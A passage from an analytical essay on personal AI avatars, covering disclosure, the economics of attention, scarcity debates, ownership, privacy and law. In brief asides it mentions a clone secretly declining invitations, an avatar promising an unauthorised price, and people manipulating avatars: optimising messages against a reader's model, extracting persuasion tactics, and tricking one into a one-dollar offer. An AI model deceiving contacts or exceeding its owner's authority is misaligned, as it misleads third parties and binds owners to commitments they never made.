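
The most basic problem is that contacts might mistake an avatar for its owner. Telling them that it is an avatar solves this, and lets them treat its answers with caution and check anything important with the owner. Contacts in *Social Media Clones* almost always wanted to know when they were talking to a clone. They reacted worst to the clone that secretly turned down invitations, and were more accepting when they knew they were chatting with a clone.

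Owners were sometimes less keen on disclosure because it can make them look lazy or uninterested. Most participants thought disclosure should depend on the situation. In practice, this would often leave the decision to the owner, who has the strongest reason not to disclose. If contacts rate messages as less helpful when they know AI wrote them, honest owners are at a disadvantage.

Disclosure could also help owners when they write for themselves, by showing that unlabelled messages are probably their own, but only if nearly everyone complies. Suppose Robert's avatar writes 80 of the 100 messages sent in his name. If the software labels 90% of the avatar's messages, 8 go out unlabelled alongside Robert's own 20, so an unlabelled message has a 71% chance of being his. If it labels only half, the chance falls to 33%. Some participants expected the mere existence of clones to make them more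 suspicious of everyone on social media, and patchy labelling would justify that suspicion.

Contacts can't tell from a label which of the avatar's answers to believe. The friend who asked about films knew a clone was answering, but needed to know the owner to recognise that the answer was wrong. Marking each reply as known, inferred or unknown, as Ask Me Anything is meant to do, would be more useful if the marks are accurate.

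Disclosing that an avatar wrote a message doesn't make the message more thoughtful. A friend who learns that an avatar wrote their birthday greeting has been treated honestly, but may be more hurt than before. The owner has to decide which messages to write personally, and the interviews suggest that close friends would expect more personally written messages than professional contacts on LinkedIn would.

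People can also become attached to an avatar when they have been told it is an AI. Many users confided in CarynAI even though it had "AI" in its name. Owners may still feel pressure to match a disclosed avatar, because some contacts said they would judge the owner by a clone even when they knew it was one.

Disclosure doesn't prevent the kind of persuasion that Baldeo's son practised, because he knew he was talking to his mother's clone and asked it for that reason. An owner could instruct an avatar not to explain how to win the owner over, which might deter a supplier who wants to find out the highest price the owner would accept. But the same instruction would make Allaire's avatar much less useful to his employees.

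## What happens to attention when everyone can send out avatars?

An avatar lets its owner send far more messages, but recipients have no more time to read them. This hardly matters while only a few people have avatars, but once everyone has one, most messages may go unread.

### The arithmetic

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who write only to each other, each person has 120 minutes a day for reading, and every message takes a minute to read. If everyone sends 100 messages a day, each person receives about 100 and can read them all. If avatars raise this to 1,000 messages each, people can read only 120 of the 1,000 they receive, or 12%.

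The senders gain a little, because each now has 120 messages read a day instead of 100, but the readers lose more. Suppose five of the messages someone receives each day matter to them, such as a friend's bad news or a job offer. With 100 messages a day, they read all five. With 1,000, if they pick what to read at random, they will read less than one of the five on average.

The effect on each sender depends on how many other people have avatars. In the table, people with avatars send 1,000 messages a day and everyone else still sends 100.

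| People with avatars | Share of messages read | Read per person with an avatar | Read per person without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – | 100 |
| 22 | 100% | 1,000 | 100 |
| 500 | 22% | 218 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 12% | 120 | – |

The first 22 avatars take no attention from other senders because they use only the 20 spare minutes that each reader had. After that, every new avatar takes attention from other senders. When half the people have avatars, those without have lost nearly four fifths of their readers and have a strong reason to get one too. Once everyone has an avatar, the number of each early user's messages that get read has fallen from 1,000 to 120.

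A thousand messages a day is a reasonable assumption, since an avatar as busy as Lennybot could send that many. But Lennybot speaks only to people who choose to call it, and they presumably want its replies. The numbers are more worrying for avatars that start conversations, like the clones in *Social Media Clones* that would make new connections for their owners.

### Why nobody holds back

Everyone in this example might prefer fewer messages, but no single sender gains by cutting back. The economist Gordon Tullock's 1980 contest model explains why. In the model, people spend money competing for a prize, such as a government favour, and each person's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending.

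Here the prize is attention worth V, and n equal senders compete for it at a cost of c per message. A sender who sends x messages gets

profit = V × x / (all messages sent) − c × x

The sender keeps adding messages until one more would cost as much as the attention it wins. When all the senders do this, each sends

x = V(n − 1) / (n²c)

Suppose Robert and nine other builders compete for customers whose attention is worth $1,000 a day in total, and writing a message takes a dollar's worth of time. Each builder sends 90 messages a day, spends $90 and wins a tenth of the attention, worth $100. If avatars cut the cost to one cent per message, each builder sends 9,000 messages but still spends $90 and wins a tenth of the attention. The customers receive 90,000 messages a day instead of 900.

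The builders don't save any money because the lower cost per message and the higher number of messages cancel out. Each one's spending, c times x, is V(n − 1)/n², which doesn't depend on c. They would all make more if they agreed to send half as many messages. At a dollar a message, each would then send 45, keep a tenth of the attention and make $55 a day instead of $10. But if the other nine kept to the agreement, Robert could send 231 messages, win 36% of the attention and make $132.

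This result holds only if everyone's costs fall together. If only Robert had a one-cent avatar, he would get 99% of the attention in the model, and each of his rivals would cut back from 90 messages to about one. That seems too extreme, because the model assumes his last message is as effective as his first, and customers would probably tire of hearing from the same builder 989 times a day. The model still shows why people might rush to get avatars that will bring them almost nothing once everyone has one.

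The hundredfold fall in cost is also only an illustration. The avatar in the Personal Imitation Game cost 3.9 cents a reply. If a person earns $20 an hour and takes two minutes to write a message, that time is worth about 67 cents, so the avatar would cut the cost by a factor of about 17. Cheaper models would lower the cost further, but the time an owner spends checking replies would add to it.

The assumption that V stays fixed is more doubtful, because the race can shrink the prize as well as waste effort. People already rate messages as less helpful when they suspect an AI wrote them, and customers who receive 9,000 messages from each builder may stop reading builders' messages. If V falls by half, the number of messages and every builder's profit also fall by half.

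### When some senders are famous

In practice, readers favor some senders over others. Suppose two people compete for attention, and readers are four times as likely to open a message from the better-known one. If a message takes both the same effort to send, then in Tullock's model they send equal numbers of messages and the better-known person gets 80% of the attention. Reducing the effort equally for both doesn't change that split. Avatars would therefore increase the better-known person's share only if something had been limiting how many messages that person sent.

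The economist Sherwin Rosen described such a limit in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), where he tried to explain why a few performers earn so much more than others who are almost as good. He argued that lesser talent is a poor substitute for greater talent, so an audience won't accept two mediocre concerts in place of one excellent one. He also argued that technology lets a performer serve a larger audience at little extra cost. A singer in a small hall can sell only as many tickets as there are seats, and the people who can't get in go to hear somebody else, but recordings let all of them listen to the star.

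So far, one person has been able to hold conversations with only a limited number of people. Rachitsky can send the same newsletter to 1.2 million people, but he can advise only a few of them personally, and the rest have to find another adviser. If his avatar gave advice as good as his own, it could advise those people too, and less famous advisers would lose them.

Lennybot is a useful test of this idea because it has removed the limit on supply. It has about 100 conversations a day, or one for every 12,000 subscribers. That is far fewer than one would expect if hundreds of thousands of readers had been waiting to talk to Rachitsky. Some may not know about the avatar, and others may have no question to ask. But Rosen's theory also predicts low demand if readers consider the avatar a poor substitute for Rachitsky.

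Avatars might also weaken the advantage of talent. If two advisers' avatars run on the same base model, and the model supplies most of their answers, the better adviser's avatar may give advice that is hardly any better. Callers would then have little but the advisers' names to choose by. Famous advisers could still have an advantage, since people tend to try a name they know, but it would come more from reputation than from skill. Callers might also give up on both avatars and ask the base model directly.

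### Filters

Even a mediocre filter helps a great deal at first, compared with picking messages at random. If a reader receives 1,000 messages a day and five matter, a filter that passes 90% of the important messages and 5% of the rest would leave about 54 to read, including four or five of the important ones. Reading them would take less than half of the 120 minutes the reader has.

If senders respond by writing ten times as many messages, the same filter passes about 504. The reader has time for only 120 of them and on average finds one of the five that matter. For the reader to find four or five again, the filter would have to let through about 1% of unwanted messages instead of 5%. Filters therefore have to keep improving as volume grows to stay equally useful.

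Simple limits may not work either. A rule that lets each sender through once a day would block little, because in the example each sender writes to each person only about once a day, and the flood comes from the number of senders. A filter that favours people the reader already knows would be more effective, but it would also keep out a newcomer with something worth reading. Signs of familiarity would also become less reliable, because an avatar with access to its owner's archive can mention the holiday that the owner and the reader took together.

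Another option is to charge for messages, an old idea for dealing with junk email. In the builders' contest, adding 99 cents to the one-cent cost of a message would bring each builder back to 90 messages a day. The builders would still spend $900 between them, but $891 of it could go to the customers as payment for reading. However, a charge that Robert's firm can easily afford might stop a poorer person from writing at all. Readers could refund the charge for welcome messages, though senders would still have to risk the money first.

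### Avatars that read

An owner could also have an avatar read for them. Robert's avatar might read all 1,000 of his messages and tell him about the 20 that seem most important. If a supplier's avatar only needs to agree a delivery date, the two avatars could settle it without taking up either owner's time. Hidalgo's voting agents would save citizens time in much the same way.

This relaxes the assumption that reading capacity is fixed, but Robert's own attention doesn't grow. Senders would compete to be among the 20 items in his summary instead of the 120 messages he used to read. They would also write for his avatar rather than for him. If they knew which base model it used, they could test hundreds of versions of a message on that model and send the one it rated most urgent. Baldeo's son did something similar when he asked his mother's clone how to persuade her.

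Machine attention also costs money. If all 1,000 people's avatars talked to each other once a day, they would have 499,500 conversations. At ten replies per conversation and 3.9 cents per reply, that would cost about $195 per person per day. Even at a hundredth of that price, each person would pay nearly $2 a day for conversations that no person takes part in. Avatars would therefore need to choose whom to talk to, which brings back the original problem on a larger scale.

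Whether reading avatars help probably depends on who controls them. Robert wants his to ignore most advertising, but a company that supplies it for free might prefer to sell a few of the 20 places to advertisers.

### The Khaby Lame deal

The best-known attempt to profit from an avatar's reach involved Khaby Lame, who became the most followed person on TikTok with silent comedy videos. The Hong Kong company Rich Sparkle Holdings announced in a January press release, *ANPA.US Closes Acquisition of TikTok Icon Khaby Lame’s Core Company* (2026), that it had completed its purchase of Step Distinctive, which manages Lame's business. Fortune (2026) reported a price of $975 million, all in shares.

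Lame had authorised the use of his face, voice and "behavioral models" to develop a digital twin. It would make videos in many languages and sell products in long livestreams across time zones, regardless of his schedule. A Chinese livestreaming company would run the whole business for 36 months. The stated aim was "not merely to monetize attention, but to industrialize it", and Rich Sparkle Holdings suggested annual sales could exceed $4 billion.

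That ambitious forecast works out at about $11 a year from each of the 360 million followers cited in the press release. Infobae's *Khaby Lame* (2026) puts his following at 252 million across all platforms, which would raise the figure to nearly $16, and his estimated annual income at $9.9 million. The forecast was for sales, not income, but it was about 400 times that amount. It also seems to have been calculated as if Lame's avatar were one of the first 22 in the table. If his followers also follow 50 other creators whose avatars all sell day and night, those creators can't all expect to earn $11 a year from each follower.

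The plan was also an odd fit for Lame, who became popular across languages because he doesn't speak in his videos. An avatar selling goods in several languages would have offered his followers something quite different.

Rich Sparkle's shares reached $150 in the days after the announcement, valuing the company at $1.8 billion, according to TheWrap's *TikTok’s Biggest Star Watched His $975 Million AI Deal Fizzle Out*. The price was $8.69 on 19 March, according to a prospectus reproduced in Benzinga's *Rich Sparkle Holdings Files Prospectus For Resale Of 3,751,755 Shares* (2026). When TheWrap's article appeared in April, the price was $8.52 and the company was worth $124 million, about an eighth of what it had supposedly paid for Lame's company. Several large brokers had blocked or restricted trading in the shares.

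The purchase may never have happened. In a filing dated 31 March, Rich Sparkle said that the deal had not closed and still depended on an investigation of the business and the stock exchange's approval. Complex reports that, under an earlier filing, the agreement would become void unless its conditions were met or waived by 28 February. When these articles appeared, no filing confirmed that Lame's company had received the 75 million shares it was promised, and Lame had removed Rich Sparkle's stock symbol from his Instagram and TikTok profiles. Infobae, writing later in 2026, still describes the sale as done but cites no filing confirming it.

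Two people in the industry told TheWrap that the affair looked like a pump-and-dump, a scheme in which insiders push up a share price with misleading claims and then sell. One doubted that Lame had knowingly taken part. These are opinions, and neither Lame nor the company responded to TheWrap's questions.

The $975 million figure is nearly useless as evidence about the economics of attention, because it was a price in shares of a company with revenue of roughly $6 million, for a purchase that the company's own filing contradicted. The collapse isn't evidence that avatars can't sell either, because investors had good reasons to doubt the deal whatever they thought of the avatar. There are no reported sales by which to judge the avatar. In July, according to a press release in Begeek's *Khaby Lame, le créateur TikTok le plus suivi au monde, devient ambassadeur* (2026), a company that sells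 mobile data to travellers signed Lame as its global ambassador. The announcement presents Lame himself and doesn't mention a digital twin.

### Other evidence from the market

Some creators have used avatars more modestly. The streamer IShowSpeed had an AI chatbot version of himself talk to his audience when he couldn't during a round-the-clock livestream. The chatbot may therefore have taken little attention from anyone else. Paris Hilton unveiled a digital twin in 2024, but Justin Miclat, who runs a talent agency for livestreamers, told TheWrap he doesn't expect such twins to replace live streamers in the short term. He has an interest in that being true, though his view fits the low demand for Lennybot.

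*AI Clones Are Coming For The Influencer Economy* (Hill, 2026) describes clones as a source of new revenue for influencers and of new worries about control over their likenesses. But one influencer's new revenue can come out of another's. A survey asking creators whether their avatars had raised their income couldn't show whether this had happened, because creators who had lost viewers might not know why.

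Inc. Arabia reports that avatars that can sell around the clock are booming in Chinese e-commerce, although it gives no figures. An avatar has a clear advantage at three in the morning, while human hosts are asleep. Suppose 100 hosts each stream for six hours a day, a total of 600 hours. If their avatars cover the other 18 hours, the total rises to 2,400. Unless viewers watch more, the average audience for each hour streamed falls to a quarter of what it was.

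Avatars might increase total viewing time, since someone who works nights may watch a host who would otherwise be off air. A platform could measure how much of an avatar's audience is new by allowing avatars in some randomly chosen product categories and not in others, then comparing total viewing time and the audiences of hosts who had no avatar. If total viewing hardly changed and those hosts lost viewers, the avatars would mostly be drawing viewers from them. None of the evidence from Lame, IShowSpeed or Chinese e-commerce comes from a comparison like this, so the size of the effect is unknown.

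### Do copies make a person less valuable?

In *Digital Duplicates and the Scarcity Problem* (2024), the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm ask whether copies of a person might make that person less valuable. They start from a common view that a life is valuable partly because there is only one of it and it can't do everything. On this view, avatars threaten that value if they make people less scarce.

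Danaher and Nyholm think the threat is plausible at first sight but disputable. The opposing view is that scarcity is a tragedy. For example, a good surgeon's time is precious because she can operate on only one patient at a time, but this is bad for the patients she can't treat.

They then distinguish two kinds of scarcity. Instrumental scarcity means that a person can't serve many goals at once or serve them indefinitely. Intrinsic scarcity means that nobody else is that person, whatever they are useful for. In their example, an identical twin who was joined to you for life and saw nearly everything you saw still couldn't replace you if you died. They argue that avatars reduce instrumental scarcity to some extent, with widely varying effects on value, but don't reduce intrinsic scarcity and may even increase it.

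Suppose a doctor gives ten consultations a day, each worth $200 to the patient. If her avatar gave another 1,000 adequate consultations, worth $20 each on average, the total value would rise from $2,000 to $22,000. One more consultation would be worth much less than before, so the doctor might have to lower her fee. Her instrumental value to the world would have risen even if the price of her time fell. Much of the scarcity problem's initial plausibility seems to come from confusing instrumental value with price.

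#### Is there a problem at all?

In *There is No Scarcity Problem* (2024), Lundgren analyzes Danaher and Nyholm's argument and rejects the threat entirely, concluding that the thesis has no support. He accepts that it would be among the most important insights in the ethics of technology if it were true, because duplication is so simple.

The argument that scarcity creates value looks weak. An old shopping list is unique, but nobody treasures it. Rarity can raise the price of something people already want, but it doesn't give them a reason to want it. A defender could reply that people are already valuable, so rarity can make them more so. That may be true of an expert's time, but it is less convincing for a child, whose parents wouldn't love her less if she had a twin.

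Nyholm (2024), in *Digital Duplicates and Personal Scarcity*, replies to Lundgren and another group of critics. He describes the original question as how duplicates "might be seen as affecting" the value of people, both as unique individuals and as scarce resources. This is milder than claiming that duplicates reduce that value. Since the original paper also called the role of scarcity disputable, he and Lundgren may disagree more about whether the initial worry deserved to be taken seriously than about avatars themselves.

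#### Relationships

The other critics, Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), think the distinction between the two kinds of scarcity isn't entirely clear. Intrinsic scarcity sometimes seems to mean that a person is one of a kind, and sometimes that they have their own point of view. Their paper, *Digital Duplicates, Relational Scarcity, and Value*, focuses on relational scarcity, the limits on how many relationships someone can keep up and how deep these can be.

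They argue that an avatar can relax the first limit but not directly the second. In their example, a close friend called Eve chats with your avatar. She is talking to an imitation of you, and you don't experience the conversation and may never hear about it. Voinea and colleagues think a relationship can be valuable in itself only if both partners experience it, so the avatar can't take your place in that respect. It could still be useful to Eve, or to a lonely grandparent abroad who talked to it between video calls.

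Avatars might also deepen relationships indirectly, by handling routine conversations and leaving their owners more time for the people they care about most. The contest model gives a reason to doubt this, because its builders spent as much on messages after the cost fell as they had before. An owner who competes for customers may similarly spend the saved hours checking many more conversations. The benefit seems more likely for someone who uses an avatar to answer dull questions than for someone who uses it to win an audience.

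#### Groups

In *Digital Duplicates and Collective Scarcity*, Lange extends the argument from individuals to groups. He distinguishes organised groups such as teams and committees, which need people to fill particular roles, from groups such as cultural communities, whose members share certain features. A board with too few members present to make a decision could use the absent members' avatars. But Lange expects that relying too much on avatars would erode the trust and collaboration that made the board worth having. He also worries that a community's traditions could lose their meaning if avatars spread them without anyone living by them.

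He offers these as conceptual possibilities rather than findings. The fidelity studies support part of his worry about committees, because the avatars in the mega-study gave less varied answers than their owners did. If five of a board's seven members sent avatars that ran on the same base model, the seven votes might not reflect seven independent opinions. The minutes would look normal, so an outsider might not notice the lack of independence.

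#### Rare talents

Miyahara and Shimizu, in another response to Danaher and Nyholm, stress rare talents, which are only one of the reasons people are valued. An avatar of Baldeo doesn't make her less of a mother to her son, however good its advice is. But if clients pay a consultant only for a skill that few others have, a working copy of that skill could replace most of what they wanted from the consultant.

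How serious this is depends on whether an avatar can copy the talent. The models trained on individual chess players reproduced some of their characteristic moves, including mistakes, but chess provides a precise record of every decision, and an adviser's judgement leaves a much patchier one. The greater danger to rare talent may be a general model that can do the same work without copying anyone, which would make the talent less scarce even if nobody built an avatar.

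### Do copies make the original's time more prized?

The opposite prediction is that having many avatars around would make people want the real person more. Voinea and colleagues suggest that meeting the real person might seem more special by contrast, because that person's conscious attention remains limited. For the same reason, meeting in person would also be proof of effort. Robert's avatar can send 9,000 messages, but Robert can visit only a few customers a day, so a visit shows that he considers the customer worth the trip.

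Shipley's students at Harvard Business School provide a little evidence, since they wanted to meet him rather than his AI double. The company that signed Lame as its ambassador also wanted the celebrity himself. But both cases show only that people value the original more than the copy, not that they value the original more than they did before the copy existed.

An avatar can raise or lower demand for its owner's time. Suppose 100 students want to meet a professor who has 20 appointments. If his avatar answers 60 of them well enough that they no longer need a meeting, and leads ten new students to want one, demand falls to 50. His appointments are still full, but they are easier to get. If the avatar satisfies only 20 students and leads 60 new ones to want a meeting, demand rises to 140. A business school could test this by offering a professor's avatar to one class but not another, then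 comparing the number of meeting requests.

The second outcome is more likely when people want to talk to the owner for its own sake, as they might with a celebrity. When they mainly want answers, as Robert's customers do when they ask when the tiles will arrive, a good avatar would probably reduce demand for the owner. An avatar is also unlikely to raise demand much if few people wanted to talk to its owner in the first place.

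Even where avatars make the original person's time more prized, the benefit goes mainly to that person, who can charge more or be choosier about whom to meet. The executive coach's avatar gives something new to people who can't pay her fee. But an employee who used to get ten minutes with the chief executive and now gets the avatar has lost something, and those ten minutes are harder to get back because they have become more valuable.

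## Who owns an avatar, and who answers for it?

The person an avatar represents doesn't necessarily own it legally. A company hosts the model, an employer may hold many of the records, and other people wrote much of the archive. If the avatar promises a client something, it isn't obvious who has to keep the promise.

### The case for the owner

*Who Owns My AI Twin?* (Jurcys, Greenwald and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should be the moral and legal owners of their avatars. It borrows terms from the Japanese anime *Ghost in the Shell*, calling the personal data the ghost and the infrastructure that runs it the shell. A newer shell can replace the old one, but without the ghost the avatar would represent nobody in particular, so the paper concludes that whoever owns the data should own the avatar.

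This moves the difficulty to the data, and Jurcys and colleagues acknowledge that most American and European legal scholars have rejected data ownership. They therefore limit their claim to data that a person has gathered in a private store, on a device or in a personal cloud account. They then apply three traditional tests for property. The asset must have clear boundaries, which the store provides, the person must have exclusive control of it, which a password provides, and it must be worth something to them. They think an avatar built on such a store can pass the same tests.

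Exclusive control is the weakest of the three. Jurcys and colleagues point out that someone who buys a mechanical watch no longer needs the maker, whereas the company hosting an avatar takes part in all its conversations. They therefore insist that the host must not be able to cut people off from their avatars, and that people must be able to move their avatars to another platform. These demands are sensible, but they describe control that people ought to have and don't show that today's avatars pass the test.

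Owners can also sell their property, and creditors can seize it. Caryn Marjorie sold the rights to her digital version and then felt she had lost control of it. Full ownership wouldn't have prevented that, because owners are free to sell. She would have been better protected if she'd had a right to switch the avatar off and couldn't sign that right away, though a buyer would then have paid less.

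### The company that hosts it

The host can argue that its model contributes most of an avatar's value. Jurcys and colleagues estimate that an old-fashioned gaming avatar was about 90% shell, but they believe that most of a personal avatar's value comes from the ghost. The mega-study gives the host some support, because hundreds of answers from each owner made the avatars barely more accurate than the base model alone.

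But accuracy is a poor basis for dividing ownership, because the same base model serves millions of people and only the data distinguishes Robert's avatar from his competitor's. The host can keep its model and code while Robert keeps his archive, his corrections and the system's notes about him. He can take these elsewhere without owning the model.

But moving an avatar is harder than moving a folder. If the builder fine-tuned it with LoRA, the added weights work only with the base model they were trained to modify. To use a different model, Robert would have to train new weights, and the avatar's manner might change even though his data hadn't. A right to portability would still be valuable, but it wouldn't guarantee him the same avatar.

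For now, the host's terms of service largely determine who owns an avatar. Jurcys and colleagues note that in online games, the company usually owns the characters and players get only a licence to use them.

### The employer

Harvard Business School is a documented example of an employer with avatars of its staff: it has video avatars of its professors. The avatars combine the school's research with each professor's expertise, so neither the school nor the professor could easily withdraw its contribution.

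Employers have a stronger claim to the records than hosts do. In the United States, employers normally own the copyright in what employees write as part of their job, although many universities make an exception for academics. Circle therefore probably owns much of the internal communication behind Jeremy Allaire's avatar, but that doesn't mean Circle could keep running the avatar if he left.

Suppose a foreman resigns after 12 years. His employer can keep his notes on which suppliers deliver late, and it can reasonably let software search them. But it shouldn't keep a chatbot that uses his name and tells new workers what he thinks of those suppliers. He may have changed his mind or joined a competitor, and he can't correct what the chatbot says. A fair rule would let employers keep the information a former employee recorded, but not a chatbot that impersonates him.

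An employee's agreement is also less free than a chief executive's. Someone whose manager asks for ten hours of interviews may suspect that the avatar will replace them, but refusing could put their job at risk. European data protection law treats consent as doubtful when one side has this much power over the other. A California law in force since 2025 makes some contract clauses about digital replicas unenforceable if they lack a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the worker had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate them. But it covers only replicas of a worker's voice or visual likeness, so a chatbot trained on the foreman's emails would probably fall outside it.

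### The contacts

The archive behind the Personal Imitation Game shows how little exclusive control people have over their message data. About 265,000 of its messages came from the 2,949 people its owner had written to, an average of about 90 each. Most of those messages are presumably also on the senders' phones.

He could own the collection without owning everything in it. Under long-standing law, the recipient of a paper letter owns the paper, but the writer keeps the copyright in the words. Possession alone is not enough to run an avatar, because the avatar uses the contents to talk to other people.

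Asking everyone for permission would take 98 hours at two minutes per person, and many wouldn't remember him, since about half of the conversations began and ended within a day. Leaving out the contacts' messages wouldn't solve the problem, because the owner's own messages can still reveal things about the other person ("So sorry about your dad's diagnosis").

#### ChatGPT and Apple Messages

A commercial product has since made such archives much easier to use. A plugin released on 20 August lets ChatGPT's Mac app read and search a user's text messages and prepare or send new ones, according to OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT Business* (2026). By default, the user must approve each message and its recipients. iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026) reports that users can also choose to "always allow" sending to a particular chat. OpenAI warns that this removes the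 final review, but users can revoke the permission in the settings.

OpenAI's Messages plugin has the access an avatar would need, but it isn't an avatar, because it works for the user without necessarily imitating them. The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to* points out that the plugin can analyse the user's message archive and describe whom they talk to and what about.

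OpenAI told Sataua (2026, *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*) that ChatGPT reads a user's text messages only when a request specifically calls for them and doesn't build an index of the archive. Users have to install a plugin and grant several permissions, including access to the whole disk. ChatGPT conversations that contain messages stay on the user's Mac by default. If the user stores a conversation in the cloud, its messages can remain there until the user deletes it, and may inform what ChatGPT remembers about the user.

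The person at the other end gives none of these permissions. Paul Walsh, a security expert, told Sataua that the integration was "one of the most dangerous things I have seen in technology" and compared it to spyware. Dave Richardson of the security company Lookout thought that "a little too strong", since spyware works without the user's permission, but he also saw a significant risk. End-to-end encryption protects a message only in transit between devices, so software can still read it after it arrives if the recipient allows it.

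9to5Mac, by contrast, argues that the plugin shouldn't be a privacy concern for Apple, because the messages are files on the user's computer and the user decides who may read them. The Freedom of the Press Foundation calls the plugin a privacy nightmare, but adds that contacts could always take screenshots and store them anywhere, so the underlying problem is whether you trust the person you are writing to.

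That is true, but a screenshot takes some effort and usually exposes one conversation. Software can search ten years of conversations in seconds, and the person who installs it may not think of this as betraying anyone. Storing the results on the Mac only partly solves the problem because, as the Foundation notes, OpenAI still processes the conversation when someone uses ChatGPT. Holland & Hart, a law firm, advises lawyers to keep message-by-message approval switched on and to avoid texting about highly sensitive matters.

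#### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity explains why a contact might object even if nothing leaks to the public. On her account, privacy requires that information flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it, not that it stay secret. Those norms cover who receives the information, whom it concerns and the terms on which it is passed on.

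Suppose a friend texts Robert about her divorce. She might expect him to tell his wife, but she wouldn't expect his avatar to retrieve her message while advising a client who is redesigning a house after a separation, even if it never named her. Robert may draw on the divorce too, but he can judge what she would mind, and strangers can't question his memory a hundred times a day.

One weakness of this approach is that norms change. If everyone came to assume that software reads every message, the same flow might count as normal. Nissenbaum answers by asking whether a new practice serves the purposes of the setting, and private messages lose much of their purpose if friends stop confiding in each other.

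#### The household exemption

The GDPR, the European data protection law, gives contacts only limited rights because it doesn't apply to what people do with personal data "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Wellyanto and colleagues stress that this exemption places the activity outside the law's scope but doesn't amount to permission. They think it is unlikely to cover a research project like theirs.

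In 2003, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption didn't cover a Swedish church volunteer who had written about her colleagues on a public web page. A self-clone that only Robert talks to would probably be exempt, and so might an avatar that advises his children. An avatar that deals with clients would not be exempt, because it serves his business, so he would need a legal basis for using his contacts' messages. The exemption also doesn't cover companies that supply the tools, so a company that hosts an avatar may have duties even when its customer has none.

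Wellyanto and colleagues propose putting the controls in the messaging platforms, which could notify the other person, let them refuse for a particular conversation and let them withdraw access later. This seems the best available proposal for new messages. However, the platform can't reach a contact who left years ago, and the controls don't work if software reads a copy of the messages on the user's computer, as the Apple Messages plugin does. For old archives, a reasonable minimum would be to use contacts' messages only to make sense of the owner's replies, and never as a source of facts that the avatar can repeat.

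### When is an avatar permissible?

In 2024, Danaher and Nyholm proposed a "minimally viable permissibility principle", which holds that an avatar is permissible if it meets five conditions. Allaire's avatar, which his employees use to try out proposals, is a good test case for it.

*Informed consent to its creation and ongoing use.* Allaire built the avatar himself and opened it to his staff, so he clearly consents. His consent needs to be ongoing because he might agree to an avatar that comments on proposals but object two years later to one that conducts appraisals.

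*Some minimal positive value.* The avatar lets more than 1,000 people get a reaction without waiting for a meeting. Even a mediocre imitation would probably meet this condition.

One condition is transparency towards the people who deal with the avatar. Employees who use the "Jeremy Allaire skill" know that it is a tool. The condition would not be met if Allaire used it to answer their emails under his own name without telling them.

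To mitigate harms and risks appropriately, Circle would at least need to check the avatar's verdicts against Allaire's and stop anyone from treating its approval as a decision. Allaire's view that the avatar captures his thinking isn't enough.

*There is no reason to think that the situation requires the real person.* A rough draft doesn't require Allaire, but dismissing someone or hearing a complaint of harassment does.

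The avatar therefore seems permissible for reviewing proposals if someone checks it, but not as a general substitute for him. This result is useful because it lets people approve or reject a particular use rather than the whole technology.

Fenwick and Jurcys (2025), in *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract*, object that the principle doesn't specify who owns the data or how to enforce the conditions. They want data to be private by default and people to have enforceable rights to exclude others from it. Jurcys co-founded a personal data company, so he has an interest in such a system. Fenwick and Jurcys also report Miyahara and Shimizu's complaint that the principle doesn't account for the value lost when someone clones a rare talent.

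A more serious gap is that the consent condition covers only the person copied. Allaire's internal communications presumably include exchanges with employees who never agreed to their use as training material. The harm mitigation condition could cover these employees, but their protection would then depend mostly on the vaguest of the five conditions, and Danaher and Nyholm themselves think the risks are hard to mitigate appropriately.

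### Laws on faces, voices and labels

Legislators wrote most of the relevant laws in response to deepfakes, which are realistic fake images and recordings of real people. These laws apply to imitations of a person's appearance or voice, so they often don't cover an avatar that only writes.

| Rule | What it covers | A text-only avatar |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 (from 2 August 2026) | Telling people that they are dealing with AI; labelling deepfakes | Needs disclosure, unless it's obvious |
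| Tennessee's ELVIS Act (from July 2024) | Name, photograph, voice and likeness | Covers use of the name, but not the style or reasoning |
| Danish government proposal (2025) | Realistic digital imitations of appearance and voice | Outside its main protection |
| China's deep synthesis rules (from January 2023) | Labels; separate consent for editing someone's face or voice | Needs a label, but the consent rule doesn't reach it |

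The EU AI Act requires a system's provider to design it so that people learn they are interacting with AI. If the avatar only drafts a reply that Robert sends himself, the client arguably isn't interacting with an AI system. Providers must also mark synthetic output in a form that software can detect, though a 2026 amendment gave existing systems a few extra months to comply with this requirement. The Act doesn't require Robert's consent to the avatar, so a company that built one without his permission could comply with the disclosure rule by labelling it "AI".

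In the United States, protection varies greatly from state to state. The proposed federal NO FAKES Act would create a national right over digital replicas, but only of a person's voice and visual likeness. Copyright protects the words someone wrote, but not their opinions or way of arguing.

China may go further. Its Civil Code already protects people's likenesses and voices. In April 2026, the country's internet regulator published draft rules that would also forbid using someone's personal information to create a digital human without their consent. The rules could cover private messages as well as photographs, although it isn't clear that an avatar without a face would count as a digital human.

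A law against copying someone's reasoning would be hard to write. Other advisers could have given Lennybot's answer about peanut brittle, and none of them should need Lenny Rachitsky's permission. A law based on which data the builder used and whose name is on the avatar would be more workable. A consultant could then give Rachitsky's kind of advice, but couldn't feed his private emails to a model and sell the result as him.

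### Promises and defamation

Suppose Robert's avatar tells a client that he will tile her kitchen by Thursday for $4,000, when the job would cost him $6,000. She has no reason to doubt the price, and she turns down another builder.

In the closest well-known case, a British Columbia tribunal ruled in 2024 on a chatbot on Air Canada's website that had wrongly told a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay. The case involved a company and the decision doesn't bind other courts, but the reasoning fits Robert well, since he chose to let the avatar speak for him and profits when it wins work.

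American law also allows software to make contracts without anyone reviewing them. A uniform act adopted by most states lets two electronic agents form a contract even if no person knew of the terms. Robert could protect himself with a clear notice that the avatar can't agree prices, if clients see it before they rely on an answer. He would also have a good defence against someone who tricked the avatar into offering a kitchen for a dollar, because that person couldn't reasonably have believed the offer was serious.

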